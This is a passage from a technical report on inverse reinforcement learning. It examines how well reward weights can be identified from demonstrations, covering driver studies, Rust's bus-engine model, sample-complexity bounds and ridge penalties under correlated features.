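In *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Wu and Lv (2020) estimated separate weights for individual drivers on a 640-metre stretch of US Highway 101. They used eight features: speed, longitudinal and lateral acceleration, jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), closeness to the cars in front and behind, collisions, and the braking a manoeuvre forces on others. For each scene, they generated about 30 possible five-second trajectories that differed in final speed and lane, then applied the maximum-entropy model to them.

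They assumed that drivers put a weight of −10 on collisions, because fixing the weight gave more accurate predictions than learning it. The recorded drivers presumably did not crash, so a learned weight, like the penalty for the underpass that nobody used, would have diverged unless its size was penalized.

The learned weights predicted driving fairly well. For 100 drivers, Huang and colleagues took the three most probable trajectories in each test scene and measured the distance from the closest endpoint to the driver's real position. The distance averaged 2.07 metres with weights learned for each driver and 2.68 metres with one set for all drivers. A conventional traffic model had an error of 4.50 metres.

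The comparison probably overstates how well the personal weights perform. Each driver was on the recorded stretch for 50 to 70 seconds, from which Huang and colleagues took 50 five-second segments. These total 250 seconds, so they must overlap heavily. Huang and colleagues trained on a random 35 segments and tested on the other 15, so most test segments contain moments also used in training. The shared weights came from only 20 vehicles, so they benefited less from this overlap.

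Because the segments overlap, they also provide less evidence about each driver than their number suggests. Seventy seconds contain at most 14 non-overlapping five-second segments, and the fit estimates seven weights from them. A small ridge penalty keeps the estimates finite, but differences between two drivers' weights may still be largely noise.

Acceleration and jerk are especially hard to separate because of how the method generates trajectories. Their longitudinal part is a polynomial that ends with zero acceleration. If the car also starts with zero acceleration and changes its speed by $\Delta v$ over $T$ seconds, integrating the polynomial gives

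$$\int_0^T|\text{acceleration}|\,dt=|\Delta v|,\qquad \int_0^T|\text{jerk}|\,dt=\frac{3|\Delta v|}{T}.$$

The two features are then exactly proportional across the candidate trajectories, apart from small changes when a simulated car follows them, so the scene provides no information about how to divide the driver's dislike of speed changes between acceleration and jerk. Scenes where the car is already accelerating provide some, because the features are less strongly correlated. With an initial acceleration of 0.5 m/s², their correlation across the 11 target speeds is about 0.8. A driver's separate weights on acceleration and jerk therefore depend mostly on scenes where the driver was already speeding up or slowing down.

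Errors in the model of other drivers also affect the results. In the main version, nearby cars brake if a candidate trajectory comes too close to them. When Huang and colleagues removed this reaction, the training error fell from 1.57 to 1.53 metres, but the test error rose from 2.07 to 2.15 metres. Because the less realistic model fitted the training data better, a good training fit is weak evidence that the learned weights are correct.

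### Drivers at roundabouts

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2020) published the weights they learned in two driving situations in *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*. They used 80 recorded trips through a roundabout without interaction with other cars, and 150 pairs in which one car merged in front of or behind another. They scaled the weights so that longitudinal acceleration has weight 1.

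| Feature | Driving alone | Merging |
|---|---|---|
| Longitudinal acceleration | 1 | 1 |
| Longitudinal jerk | 0.363 | 0.007 |
| Deviation from the speed limit | 0.14 | 0.102 |
| Lateral acceleration | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Predicted distance to the other car | not used | 0.007 |
| Predicted gap at the point where paths cross | not used | 0.022 |

The weight on jerk is about 50 times smaller in the merging data. Wu and colleagues conclude that drivers pay less attention to jerk when they interact with others. That may be true, but the table gives no standard errors, and several other causes would produce the same drop.

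Jerk and acceleration are correlated, which makes their separate weights uncertain. Wu and colleagues also penalise the absolute size of the weights. Such a penalty tends to keep one of two correlated features and shrink the other's weight towards zero, and which feature it keeps can depend on the sample.

Feature scaling could also contribute to the drop. Wu and colleagues divide each feature by its largest value in the data set. If they did this separately for the two situations, a smaller maximum jerk among the merging cars would lower the scaled weight even if drivers disliked jerk just as much. Because the feature is squared jerk, a maximum jerk one-seventh as large would account for the whole drop.

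The tiny weight on lateral acceleration is also ambiguous. Drivers may not care about lateral acceleration, or every reasonable path around the same curve may produce about the same amount of it.

Prediction errors do not settle these questions. The average position error was 0.21 metres for cars driving alone and 0.066 metres for merging cars, both lower than with three competing methods. On a different road layout, the errors were 0.74 and 0.072 metres. The merging weights therefore transferred well to the new layout tested, but the weights for driving alone did much worse. Their larger error could come from weak directions in the original data, a missing feature or a different way of driving at the new site.

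### When to replace a bus engine

Econometricians faced the same estimation problem decades earlier. In 1987 John Rust modelled how Harold Zurcher, who managed a fleet of buses, decided each month whether to replace an engine. In the canonical version of the problem, as *A Recursive Partitioning Approach for Dynamic Discrete Choice Modeling* (2022) describes it, the manager weighs a large payment now against maintenance costs that rise with mileage. The unknown weights are the cost of replacement and the cost per mile. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* points out that models of this type have the same structure as maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

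Zurcher replaced engines after about five years on average, at more than 200,000 miles, so replacements were rare. A higher replacement cost can offset a higher maintenance cost. For simplicity, suppose a manager considers only the current month and has a temperature of 1. With a replacement cost of 8 and a maintenance cost of 2 per 100,000 miles, the manager replaces an engine at 200,000 miles with probability 1.8%, the same as with costs of 10 and 3.

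| Mileage | Replacements per 1,000 monthly decisions, costs 8 and 2 | Costs 10 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| 200,000 | 18 | 18 |
| 300,000 | 119 | 269 |

Only engines well below or well above 200,000 miles distinguish the two hypotheses. The manager very rarely replaces the low-mileage engines, and few high-mileage engines remain because many have already been replaced. If the manager also considered future costs, as Zurcher does in Rust's model, the replacement probabilities would differ, but the same difficulty could arise. *Solving Dynamic Discrete Choice Models Using Smoothing and Sieve Methods* (2019) uses benchmark costs that make the probability of replacement vary more with mileage than it does in Rust's study. This suggests that Rust's data offer less contrast between low and high mileage than the benchmark does, although the comparison does not measure the curvature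 of his likelihood.

It is also hard to tell whether Zurcher responded to an engine's mileage or its age, because the two are nearly collinear. *Sufficient Statistics for Unobserved Heterogeneity in Structural Dynamic Logit Models* (2018) replaces mileage with the time since the last replacement and reports a correlation of 0.9552 between the two in Rust's data. In a model that included both, this correlation would imply a variance inflation factor of about 11 and standard errors 3.4 times as large as without it. The calculation is rough because the information matrix gives more influence to months in which the decision was uncertain. Dropping one variable removes the inflation, but the weight on the remaining variable then absorbs most of the dropped variable's effect.

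Part of the reward is also unidentifiable. If keeping an engine has a fixed monthly cost as well as a cost per mile, the analyst can infer only the difference between the replacement cost and the fixed cost from the observed choices, and usually sets the fixed cost to zero.

The remaining weights are identifiable partly because Rust assumed a particular distribution for the unobserved influences on each decision. *Semiparametric Bayesian Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2022) relaxes this assumption and recovers a set of possible weights instead of a single pair. A small standard error in the original model would not reflect this uncertainty.

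The estimated coefficients also depend on the assumed timing of decisions. *Identification and Estimation of Continuous-Time Dynamic Discrete Choice Games* (2025) fits the same data with a model in which the manager can act at any moment, and reports coefficients of −1.711 for mileage and −9.643 for replacement. Assuming instead that the manager decides once a month makes the estimated cost of mileage smaller, because the model must still match the observed replacement times.

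*Structural Estimation of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2020) changes another part of the model by allowing an engine to be in a good or bad condition that the analyst cannot see directly. Fitting this version to Rust's group of buses with 1975 engines lowers the negative log-likelihood from 4,495 to 3,819. Some of this improvement may come from better predictions of monthly mileage, which the model also covers, rather than of replacement.

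The meaning of the maintenance weight depends on the engine's hidden condition. At 300,000 miles, the estimated monthly cost is about $28 for an engine in good condition and $120 for one in bad condition. A model with a single cost per mile has to combine these two costs, no matter how much data it uses.

### What could stand in for the true weights

In the control and walking simulations, some wrong weights produced almost the right behaviour. The researchers noticed the errors only because they knew the true weights. If the walking data had come from a person, the fit with irrelevant features would have looked better than the noisy fit, even though its weights were less accurate.

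Researchers cannot directly observe the true weight a driver puts on jerk. Asking drivers or testing them in other situations would help, but people may describe their preferences badly or change them with the situation. If two sets of weights disagree, at least one could be inaccurate, or the driver could behave differently in the two situations.

The weights in the bus study can be checked more directly because they represent money. Choices determine them only up to a common scale, and the 2020 study converts them into dollars using the average replacement cost of $7,513. The estimated maintenance cost is therefore a ratio of two weights multiplied by a known price, and an analyst with the garage's repair bills could compare it with what the company paid. A mismatch would not necessarily mean the estimate was wrong, since Zurcher may also have counted breakdowns and passenger complaints,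 which would not appear in the bills.

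## How many demonstrations are needed

An analyst who cannot check the weights against outside evidence, such as a garage's repair bills, must rely on the demonstrations. The number needed depends on whether the goal is to predict choices or to estimate the weights. In the city with many routes, 100 trips are enough to predict the driver's choices well at any correlation between time and distance savings. But at a correlation of 0.98, reducing the standard error of the weight on time to 0.1 takes about 2,525 trips.

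Theorists express such requirements as sample-complexity bounds. An upper bound is a sample size at which some method succeeds to within error ε with probability at least 1 − δ. A lower bound is a sample size below which every method fails on at least one problem. The definition of success varies between published bounds, as does the definition of a sample, which may be a whole trip, a single transition or a query to a simulator. All the bounds below assume a fixed environment; an analyst who can choose where the demonstrator acts may need fewer demonstrations.

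### Matching the demonstrator's performance

The least demanding goal is to find a policy that earns about as much reward as the demonstrator, whatever the true weights are. Abbeel and Ng (2004) pursued it in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and Syed and Schapire (2007) in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*. In *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Komanduru and Honorio (2019) distinguish Abbeel and Ng's goal from finding a reward that makes the expert's policy optimal.

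This goal needs few demonstrations because a linear reward depends on behaviour only through the feature averages. Suppose each feature's total over a trip lies in a range of width $B$. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent bounded quantities strays from its mean, gives a number of trips that puts all $d$ averages within ε of their true values:

$$n\ge\frac{B^2}{2\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{2d}{\delta}.$$

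A policy that reproduces the demonstrated averages then earns within ε of the demonstrator's reward if the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. For the commuter with two routes, minutes have a range of 5 and kilometres a range of 6, so $B=6$. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, 316 trips are enough.

The required number of trips does not depend on how correlated the features are. Adding an exact duplicate of the minutes feature would raise it only to 345, even though two of the weights would then be unidentifiable.

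The guarantee covers only rewards built from the chosen features. If the driver also cares about traffic lights, a policy with the right minutes and kilometres may still pass too many of them. For the guarantee to hold under any reward, the policy has to reproduce the whole distribution of trips. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when two distributions are identical. They show that, for a correctly specified linear reward and deterministic transitions, this divergence falls in proportion to $d/n$. Fitting a policy directly gives a divergence of the same order if the logarithm of the policy's choice probabilities is linear in $d$ features, up to a normalising constant. So a reward model has a statistical advantage for imitation only when it describes the demonstrator with fewer parameters than a policy model would.

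### Finding a reward that yields the right policy

A policy can earn nearly as much reward as the expert's and still choose different actions where two actions are almost equally good. Komanduru and Honorio therefore look for a reward under which the expert's policy is exactly optimal. They assume that the reward depends only on the state and that the analyst knows the expert's action in every state but has to estimate where the actions lead.

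In their notation, $n$ is the number of states, $k$ the number of actions and $m$ the number of samples. Label the expert's action in each state $a_1$, and let $P_a(i)$ be the row of probabilities for the next state after action $a$ in state $i$. With discount factor γ, the vector

$$F_{ai}=\big(P_{a_1}(i)-P_a(i)\big)\,(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}$$

is the difference in expected discounted visits to each state between choosing $a_1$ and choosing $a$ in state $i$, if the agent follows the expert from then on. The expert's policy is optimal for a reward vector $R$ exactly when $F_{ai}\cdot R\ge0$ for every state and every alternative action.

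Each nonzero reward that meets this condition corresponds to a plane through the origin with all the points $F_{ai}$ on one side. In some problems every such plane touches one of the points, so the expert's policy is optimal but never strictly better than all the alternatives. Even a tiny error in the estimated points may then leave no such plane, and no finite sample is enough.

Komanduru and Honorio exclude these cases by assuming strict separability, which means that some reward $R^*$, whose entries have absolute values summing to 1, satisfies $F_{ai}\cdot R^*\ge b$ for a margin $b>0$. (They write β for the margin, but this report uses β for the temperature.) Their method picks the reward with the smallest sum of absolute values that satisfies $\hat F_{ai}\cdot R\ge1$ for the estimated points.

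The proof is short. Suppose every entry of the estimated points is within ε of its true value. Dividing $R^*$ by $b-\varepsilon$ gives a reward that satisfies all the estimated constraints, so the chosen reward $\hat R$ has absolute values summing to at most $1/(b-\varepsilon)$. Under the true transitions,

$$F_{ai}\cdot\hat R\ge1-\frac{\varepsilon}{b-\varepsilon},$$

which is at least zero when ε is no more than half the margin. The number of samples that makes ε this small is

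$$m\ge\frac{64\,g^2}{\alpha b^2}\,\log\frac{4nk}{\delta},\qquad g=\frac{1+\gamma(n-1)}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $g$ reflects how far errors in the estimated transitions can grow in the points $F_{ai}$. The formula requires that the agent can reach every state from the start in one step with probability at least α.

With α, $b$ and γ fixed, the required number of samples is of order $n^2\log(nk)$. But α may depend on the number of states. If a single first action has to reach every state, α is at most $1/n$, and the order becomes $n^3\log(nk)$. The constants are also very large, and for ten states, two actions, γ = 0.9, $b=\alpha=0.1$ and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 390 billion samples.

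An analyst who has a road map and the driver's complete policy needs no samples, because the samples serve only to estimate the transitions. The bound therefore has no bearing on how many trips are needed to learn a driver's preferences. It also involves no features, since each state has its own reward. The margin $b$ shrinks when the available actions lead to similar futures, and halving it quadruples the number of samples required. A small eigenvalue has a similar effect, but $b$ measures how clearly some reward can favour the expert's policy, not how well the data single out the true reward.

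*A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2021) proves that the same goal can require on the order of $n\log n$ samples. The proof constructs a large family of problems with two actions. In every problem, the expert's action leads to each state with equal probability, while the other action's transitions vary between problems. Each problem has a reward that makes the expert's action optimal in that problem but in no other in the family.

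The construction of the family starts with points on a high-dimensional sphere, at least a fixed angle apart, and joins neighbouring points into flat facets. Each facet defines one problem, and the direction of its centre defines the reward. Fano's inequality then limits how reliably any method can identify the correct member of a large family when each observation carries little information about it. With two actions, the upper bound exceeds the resulting lower bound by a factor of about $n$, even with α, $b$ and γ fixed, so the true requirement is known only to within that factor.

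### Estimating every compatible reward

Many rewards explain the same policy, so an analyst could estimate all of them and choose among them later. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, 2023) studies this problem for rewards between −1 and 1. It requires every truly compatible reward to be within ε of some estimated reward at every state, action and step, and vice versa.

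For $S$ states, $A$ actions and tasks of $H$ steps, they prove that some problems require a number of samples of order

$$\frac{H^3SA}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\log\frac1\delta+S\right).$$

Here $H$ is the horizon, not the information matrix. If the transition probabilities are the same at every step, $H^3$ becomes $H^2$. A simple method that samples every state, action and step equally often needs no more samples than this, apart from logarithmic factors.

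A sample here is a query to a simulator. The analyst chooses a state, an action and a step, and the simulator returns a random next state and the expert's action in the chosen state. The main theorems assume the expert's policy is known, so the samples are again used to learn the transitions. Recorded trips are less useful than these queries because the driver decides which states appear in them.

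The two terms in the bracket come from different hard problems. In one, one of the $A$ actions leads to a good state slightly more often than the rest, and the analyst has to identify it with confidence 1 − δ. In the other, each action makes some of about $S$ possible next states slightly more likely and others slightly less likely. The analyst has to learn this whole distribution, rather than one expected value, because the guarantee has to hold for every compatible reward, including the one most sensitive to estimation errors.

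Upper and lower bounds that match up to logarithmic factors can still be far apart. With 20 states, three actions, 12 steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 1/32, the lower bound, including its constants, is about 58,000 samples, and the upper bound is about 21 billion. The formulas describe how the requirement grows but are of little help in choosing a sample size.

Metelli and colleagues also found that a small error in the transitions can cause a large error in the estimated set when the analyst restricts the form of the reward. Suppose the expert's action leads to state $s_+$ with probability slightly above one half and otherwise to $s_-$, while the alternative leads to each with probability exactly one half. If the reward depends only on the state, $s_+$ must be worth at least as much as $s_-$. But if the analyst estimates that the expert's action reaches $s_+$ with probability slightly below one half,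 $s_-$ must be worth at least as much as $s_+$. A true reward of 1 in $s_+$ and −1 in $s_-$ is then at least one unit away from every reward in the estimated set, however small the error in the probability.

This matters for linear rewards because a reward that depends only on the state is a linear reward with one indicator feature per state. A guarantee for unrestricted rewards therefore may not hold for linear ones. In the example, the two actions lead to almost the same expected features, so comparing them depends on a very small difference.

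### Singling out one reward

An analyst who wants one reward from the compatible set has to add a rule for choosing it. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, use a least-squares rule. For a soft-optimal expert with policy $\pi$, temperature β and discount factor γ, the compatible rewards are exactly those of the form

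$$f(s)+\beta\log\pi(a\mid s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(s')\mid s,a\big],$$

where $f$ is any square-integrable function of the state. The least-squares rule fixes $f$, with each state and action counted in proportion to how often the expert visits it.

Their method estimates the policy by penalised maximum likelihood and then reconstructs the reward from it. They bound the error of both steps for a single long record of behaviour, whose successive observations depend on one another, whereas the bounds for trips assume independent trajectories. They also prove a lower bound for a family of compatible rewards with a fixed $f$. When the analyst does not know the transitions, a second version of the method estimates the least-squares reward from the record itself. Their bound for this version separates the error in estimating the policy from the errors in approximating the transitions and in the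 iterative computation.

The guarantee applies to the chosen representative, which may differ from the expert's actual reward. Because the error measure depends on how often the expert visits each state, errors can be large in states the expert rarely enters, and a new environment may often lead to those states. Feature correlation does not affect the guarantee, since the rule selects a reward function rather than weights. Obtaining weights would still require expressing that function in terms of features, a step that near-collinear features would make ill-conditioned.

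### Estimating the weights

For the weights of a linear reward, let $n$ again be the number of independent trips and $H$ the information matrix. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure the error $\Delta=\hat\theta-\theta$ in the norm

$$\|\Delta\|_H^2=\Delta^\top H\Delta.$$

This information norm scales an error by the curvature along its direction, so an error along a weak direction adds little to the norm. Half of the norm is approximately the loss from using the estimated weights in the source environment.

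The large-sample covariance of the estimate, $H^{-1}\Sigma H^{-1}/n$, gives the average size of this error. Multiplying it by $H$ and taking the trace leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\Delta\|_H^2\approx\frac{d_\star}{n},\qquad d_\star=\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma H^{-1}).$$

The number $d_\star$ is the effective dimension. If transitions are deterministic and the demonstrator is soft-optimal, then $\Sigma=\beta H$, so $d_\star=\beta d$. At a temperature of 1, the effective dimension then equals the number of weights, however correlated the features are.

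The reward in the city with many routes has two weights, so the expected error in the information norm after 100 trips is 0.02 at every value of $\rho$. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) contribute 0.01 each.

Chance events can raise the effective dimension above the number of weights. For the commuter whose motorway crosses a drawbridge, the effective dimension is about 4 when the weight on minutes is the only unknown, so the maximum-entropy fit needs about four times as many trips as it would without the bridge.

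The theorem that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove holds at finite sample sizes. With probability at least 1 − δ, and up to a constant factor,

$$\|\Delta\|_H^2\lesssim\frac{d_\star\log(1/\delta)}{n}+\frac{B_\phi^2\log^2(1/\delta)}{h_{\min}\,n^2},$$

where $B_\phi$ limits the length of the feature return and $h_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $H$. The smallest eigenvalue appears only in the second term, which falls as $1/n^2$ and soon becomes negligible. They assume bounded features, a known limit on the size of the weights and an eigenvalue $h_{\min}$ above zero. (If some directions are unidentifiable, the same argument works on the remaining ones.)

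The theorem does not assume that the demonstrator visits every state, which an earlier result by the same authors on recovering rewards required. It also does not assume that the linear model is correct. If the model is wrong, $\theta$ in the theorem stands for the weights that would fit best with unlimited data. For the driver who also avoids traffic lights, those weights are about (1.5, 0), so more trips bring the estimate closer to the wrong weights.

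### Why the error falls as 1/n

Earlier analyses, including Syed and Schapire's, gave bounds on the excess loss that shrink at a rate of $1/\sqrt n$ and grow quadratically with the horizon. Halving the bound takes four times as many demonstrations at that rate, compared with twice as many at a rate of $1/n$.

The improvement comes from counting the sampling noise twice. Since noise adds only a linear term to the loss, the excess loss of the fitted weights with unlimited data satisfies

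$$L(\hat\theta)-L(\theta)\le\Delta\cdot(\hat\phi-\phi^E).$$

The second factor shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. The error in the weights is caused by the noise, so it also shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, and the product shrinks as $1/n$. If we knew only that the weights were within some fixed distance of the truth, we could conclude only that the product shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$.

To prove that the weights respond in this way, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour have to rule out a loss that is steep near the true weights and almost flat further out. The curvature along a direction is the average squared feature advantage along it, divided by β. Its rate of change is an average of products of three advantages, divided by β². If a trip's total feature advantage never exceeds $B_A$ in length, the third factor in each product is at most $B_A$ for a step of length one, so the rate of change is at most $B_A/\beta$ times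 the curvature. Moving the weights a distance $r$ therefore changes the curvature along any direction by a factor of at most $e^{B_Ar/\beta}$.

Around the true weights there is consequently an ellipsoid within which the curvature stays within a factor of $e$ of its value at the centre. If the estimate lies inside it, the slope of the loss grows quickly enough that

$$\big(1-e^{-1}\big)\|\Delta\|_H^2\le\Delta\cdot(\hat\phi-\phi^E)\le\|\Delta\|_H\,\|\hat\phi-\phi^E\|_{H^{-1}}.$$

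Dividing by $\|\Delta\|_H$ bounds the error in the weights by about 1.6 times the noise in the feature averages, measured with the inverse of $H$. The mean square of that noise is exactly $d_\star/n$. The rest of the proof shows that the squared noise is rarely much larger than its mean and that, with enough trips, the estimate does lie inside the ellipsoid.

Their lower bound shows that no other method can improve on this rate in general, even if the analyst already knows that the true weights lie in a tiny neighbourhood of a given point. Once $n$ is large enough, every estimator has some weight vector in that neighbourhood for which the squared error in the information norm is at least a constant times $\beta d/n$, with probability at least one half. This bound covers biased estimators as well as unbiased ones, whereas the classical limit from Fisher information applies only to unbiased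 ones. The bound holds only for large samples, so a biased method could still do better when trips are scarce.

### From the information norm to the weights

An analyst who wants the weights themselves needs the ordinary distance. Since the curvature is at least $h_{\min}$ in every direction,

$$\|\Delta\|^2\le\frac{\|\Delta\|_H^2}{h_{\min}}.$$

Dividing by the smallest eigenvalue makes the result depend on conditioning again. In the running example with 100 trips, 0.02 divided by this eigenvalue is 0.02 at $\rho=0$ and 1.0 at $\rho=0.98$. The value of 1.0 is too high because the conversion assumes that the whole error lies along the weakest direction, when half of the 0.02 comes from the other direction. The exact expected squared distance is $\beta\,\mathrm{tr}(H^{-1})/n$, which is 0.51 at $\rho=0.98$, still 25 times its value without correlation.

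A target for one particular weight leads to a direct formula. To give a combination $c\cdot\theta$ a standard error of $s$ in a deterministic environment, the analyst needs

$$n=\frac{\beta\,c^\top H^{-1}c}{s^2}$$

trips. For the weight on time in the running example, $c=(1,0)$ and the requirement is $1/\big((1-\rho^2)s^2\big)$. A standard error of 0.1 takes 100 trips at $\rho=0$ and about 2,525 at $\rho=0.98$. The table gives the approximate number of trips for several goals, with true weights of (1, 0.5).

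| Correlation $\rho$ | Expected loss of 0.01 in the same city | Standard error of 0.1 for the sum | Correct sign of the second weight in 97.5% of samples | Time correctly ranked above distance in 97.5% of samples | Standard error of 0.1 for the first weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 200 | 15 | 31 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 133 | 20 | 61 | 133 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 105 | 81 | 307 | 526 |
| 0.98 | 100 | 101 | 388 | 1,537 | 2,525 |
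| 0.998 | 100 | 100 | 3,845 | 15,366 | 25,025 |

The last column also gives the number of trips needed to bring the expected loss down to 0.01 in a new city where the two savings are uncorrelated. When their correlation in the old city is 0.98, planning for the new city takes about 25 times as many trips as planning for the old one.

Finding the sign of a reward weight can take far fewer demonstrations than estimating its value precisely. At $\rho=0.98$, a precise estimate takes 2,525 trips, but 388 are usually enough to show that the driver dislikes extra distance, although the weight on distance then still has a standard error of about 0.26.

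The analyst can do this calculation before any trips are recorded. With known deterministic transitions, $H$ depends only on the environment, the features, the temperature and the weights, so the analyst can compute it for several plausible weight vectors and plan for the least favourable. The result is the number of independent trips needed. If the data come from a few drivers with persistent habits, more trips by the same drivers add less information than the formula implies.

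### The smallest sample the theorem covers

The finite-sample bound of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour applies only once the number of trips reaches a minimum of order

$$\frac{B_A\log(1/\delta)}{\beta\,h_{\min}}\,\max\left\{\frac{B_A d_\star}{\beta},\,B_\phi\right\}.$$

Below a minimum number of demonstrations, the estimate is not guaranteed to fall inside the ellipsoid where the curvature is nearly constant. This minimum is inversely proportional to the smallest eigenvalue, so ill-conditioning raises it even for an analyst who only wants a small error in the information norm.

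The running example shows how conservative this minimum can be. Normally distributed savings have no upper limit, so suppose the city contains no route whose pair of savings has length greater than 6. At a correlation of 0.98, this limit excludes under 1% of the driver's trips. With deterministic transitions, $B_A$ is at most $2B_\phi$, or 12. For δ = 0.05, the constants in the proof give a minimum of about 21,000 trips at $\rho=0$ and just over a million at $\rho=0.98$. Without the limit on the savings, the curvature is the same for all weights and the formula $d_\star/n$ is exact even for a single trip.

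Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove a version without a minimum sample size, but its bound on the squared error contains an extra factor that depends on the permitted size of the weights. If the analyst allows weight vectors of length up to 2 in the same city, the factor is about 2,300, which makes the bound too loose to use.

For a demonstrator who is too consistent, by contrast, the minimum reflects a real difficulty. The driver who avoids the flooding underpass 99% of the time has a penalty of 4.6, and the curvature is only 0.0099. The large-sample formula implies that 478 trips are enough to estimate the penalty to within 10%. But no finite estimate exists until the driver has used the underpass at least once, and it takes 299 trips to have a 95% chance of seeing that. Even 478 trips would include only about five passages through the underpass on average, and one or two more or fewer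 would change the estimate noticeably.

The feature is either 0 or 1, so $B_A$ is at most 1 here and the minimum is about 7,500 trips. A sample of that size has an expected 75 passages, enough for a normal distribution to approximate the estimate's distribution well. A few thousand trips would probably be enough, but the 100 in the original data set are too few to justify the large-sample formula.

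The leading term does not depend on the number of decisions in a trip. With deterministic transitions, $d_\star=\beta d$ whether the trip has three junctions or 300. More junctions may still help estimate individual weights, because each additional choice between routes with different features adds to the curvature.

### What remains open under random transitions

With deterministic transitions and a correct model, the upper and lower bounds match up to logarithmic factors. With random transitions, the lower bound is still of order $\beta d/n$, but the maximum-entropy fit has an error of order $d_\star/n$, and $d_\star$ may be much larger than $\beta d$. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove only that $d_\star$ is at most $B_\phi^2/h_{\min}$.

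Feature correlation can therefore affect even the error in the information norm. Suppose events after the choice of route, such as breakdowns and diversions, add independent noise with a variance of 0.1 to the time and distance savings in the running example. The choices are the same as before, so $H$ does not change. The effective dimension becomes

$$d_\star=2+0.1\,\mathrm{tr}(H^{-1}),$$

which is 2.2 at $\rho=0$ and 7.1 at $\rho=0.98$. Noise that hardly matters when the features are uncorrelated more than triples the error when they are nearly collinear.

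The effect on a single weight is even larger, because luck adds the most error along weak directions. The number of trips needed to estimate the weight on time with a standard error of 0.1 rises from about 2,525 to about 15,000 at $\rho=0.98$, but only from 100 to 110 at $\rho=0$.

A likelihood fit is not affected by this luck and, by a large-sample approximation, would need only about 2,525 trips. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect that a likelihood analysis like theirs would close the gap between the bounds when the model is correct. But the likelihood may not be convex here, so it is unknown whether any practical method can reach this rate, even for problems with few states and actions.

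One plausible compromise is to compute the maximum-entropy fit and then take a single Newton step on the likelihood, which moves the estimate to the optimum of the likelihood's quadratic approximation at that fit. Standard large-sample theory implies that this step removes the excess error if the model is correct and the first estimate is close. With a weak direction, however, the first estimate may be far off unless the sample is large. A finite-sample guarantee would require showing how many trips make the first estimate close enough, and that number probably also grows as the smallest eigenvalue shrinks.

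## Ridge penalties and other ways to stabilise the estimate

An analyst who has 100 trips and would need 2,525 can still get steadier weights by adding information that did not come from the demonstrations. The most common way is a ridge penalty, which adds $(\lambda/2)\|\theta\|^2$ to the loss per demonstration and so favours small weights. Hoerl and Kennard (1970) proposed it in *Ridge Regression* for regressions with correlated predictors, where estimated coefficients are often too large and sometimes have the wrong sign. The penalty helps if the true weights are small, but it acts most strongly along weak directions, where the demonstrations contain the least evidence about the true weights.

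### Shrinkage, variance and bias

Close to its minimum the loss is approximately quadratic, so one can work out the penalty's effect along each eigenvector of $H$ separately. Take an eigenvector $v$ of length one with eigenvalue $h$. Let $a$ be the true weight along $v$ and $\varepsilon$ the sampling noise in the feature averages along $v$. The penalised loss is lowest where its slope is zero:

$$h(\hat a-a)-\varepsilon+\lambda\hat a=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad\hat a=\frac{h}{h+\lambda}\Big(a+\frac{\varepsilon}{h}\Big).$$

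The term in brackets is the estimate without a penalty. The penalty multiplies that estimate by $h/(h+\lambda)$, which is close to 1 when the curvature $h$ is much larger than $\lambda$ and close to 0 when $h$ is much smaller.

With deterministic transitions and a soft-optimal demonstrator, $\varepsilon$ has variance $\beta h/n$, and the expected squared error along $v$ is

$$\frac{\beta h}{n(h+\lambda)^2}+\frac{\lambda^2a^2}{(h+\lambda)^2}.$$

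The first term is the variance, which falls as λ grows, and the second is the squared bias, which rises. At λ = 0, the variance falls at the rate $2\beta/(nh^2)$ while the squared bias has zero slope. Some positive penalty therefore always lowers the total error, as Hoerl and Kennard proved for regression.

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best penalty for a single direction, $\lambda=\beta/(na^2)$. It depends on the true weight $a$ along that direction but not on the curvature $h$. A penalty below the best value for every direction is certain to help. However, the analyst doesn't know $a$, and knows it least well where $h$ is small.

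### Three drivers with the same data

In the running example, with 100 trips and a correlation of 0.98 between time and distance savings, a penalty of λ = 0.05 multiplies the estimate's component along (1, 1) by 0.975 and its component along (1, −1) by 0.286. The penalty therefore shrinks the sum of the two weights by 2.5% and their difference by 71%.

For the driver with true weights (1, 0.5), the penalty reduces the expected total squared error from 0.505 to 0.110, of which 0.046 is variance and 0.064 is squared bias. The penalised weights vary much less between samples but are biased towards each other, with an average estimate of (0.80, 0.66).

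Suppose instead that the driver cares only about time, with weights (1.5, 0). The variance is the same, but the true difference between the weights is three times as large, so the squared bias along the weak direction is nine times as large. The total squared error rises to 0.620, which is worse than with no penalty. The average estimate is (0.95, 0.52), so distance receives about a third of the total weight even though it is irrelevant to the driver. Each penalised weight has a standard deviation of only 0.15 across samples, so an analyst who used this as the standard error would typically find the weight on distance more than three standard errors from zero.

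The estimate is even worse for a driver who likes long routes. If the true weights are (2, −0.5), the average estimate is (1.09, 0.37), which has the wrong sign for distance.

The total error falls only if the true weights differ by less than about 1.34. The unpenalised estimate of that difference has a standard error of 1.0, so 100 trips provide little evidence about whether the true difference is below this threshold.

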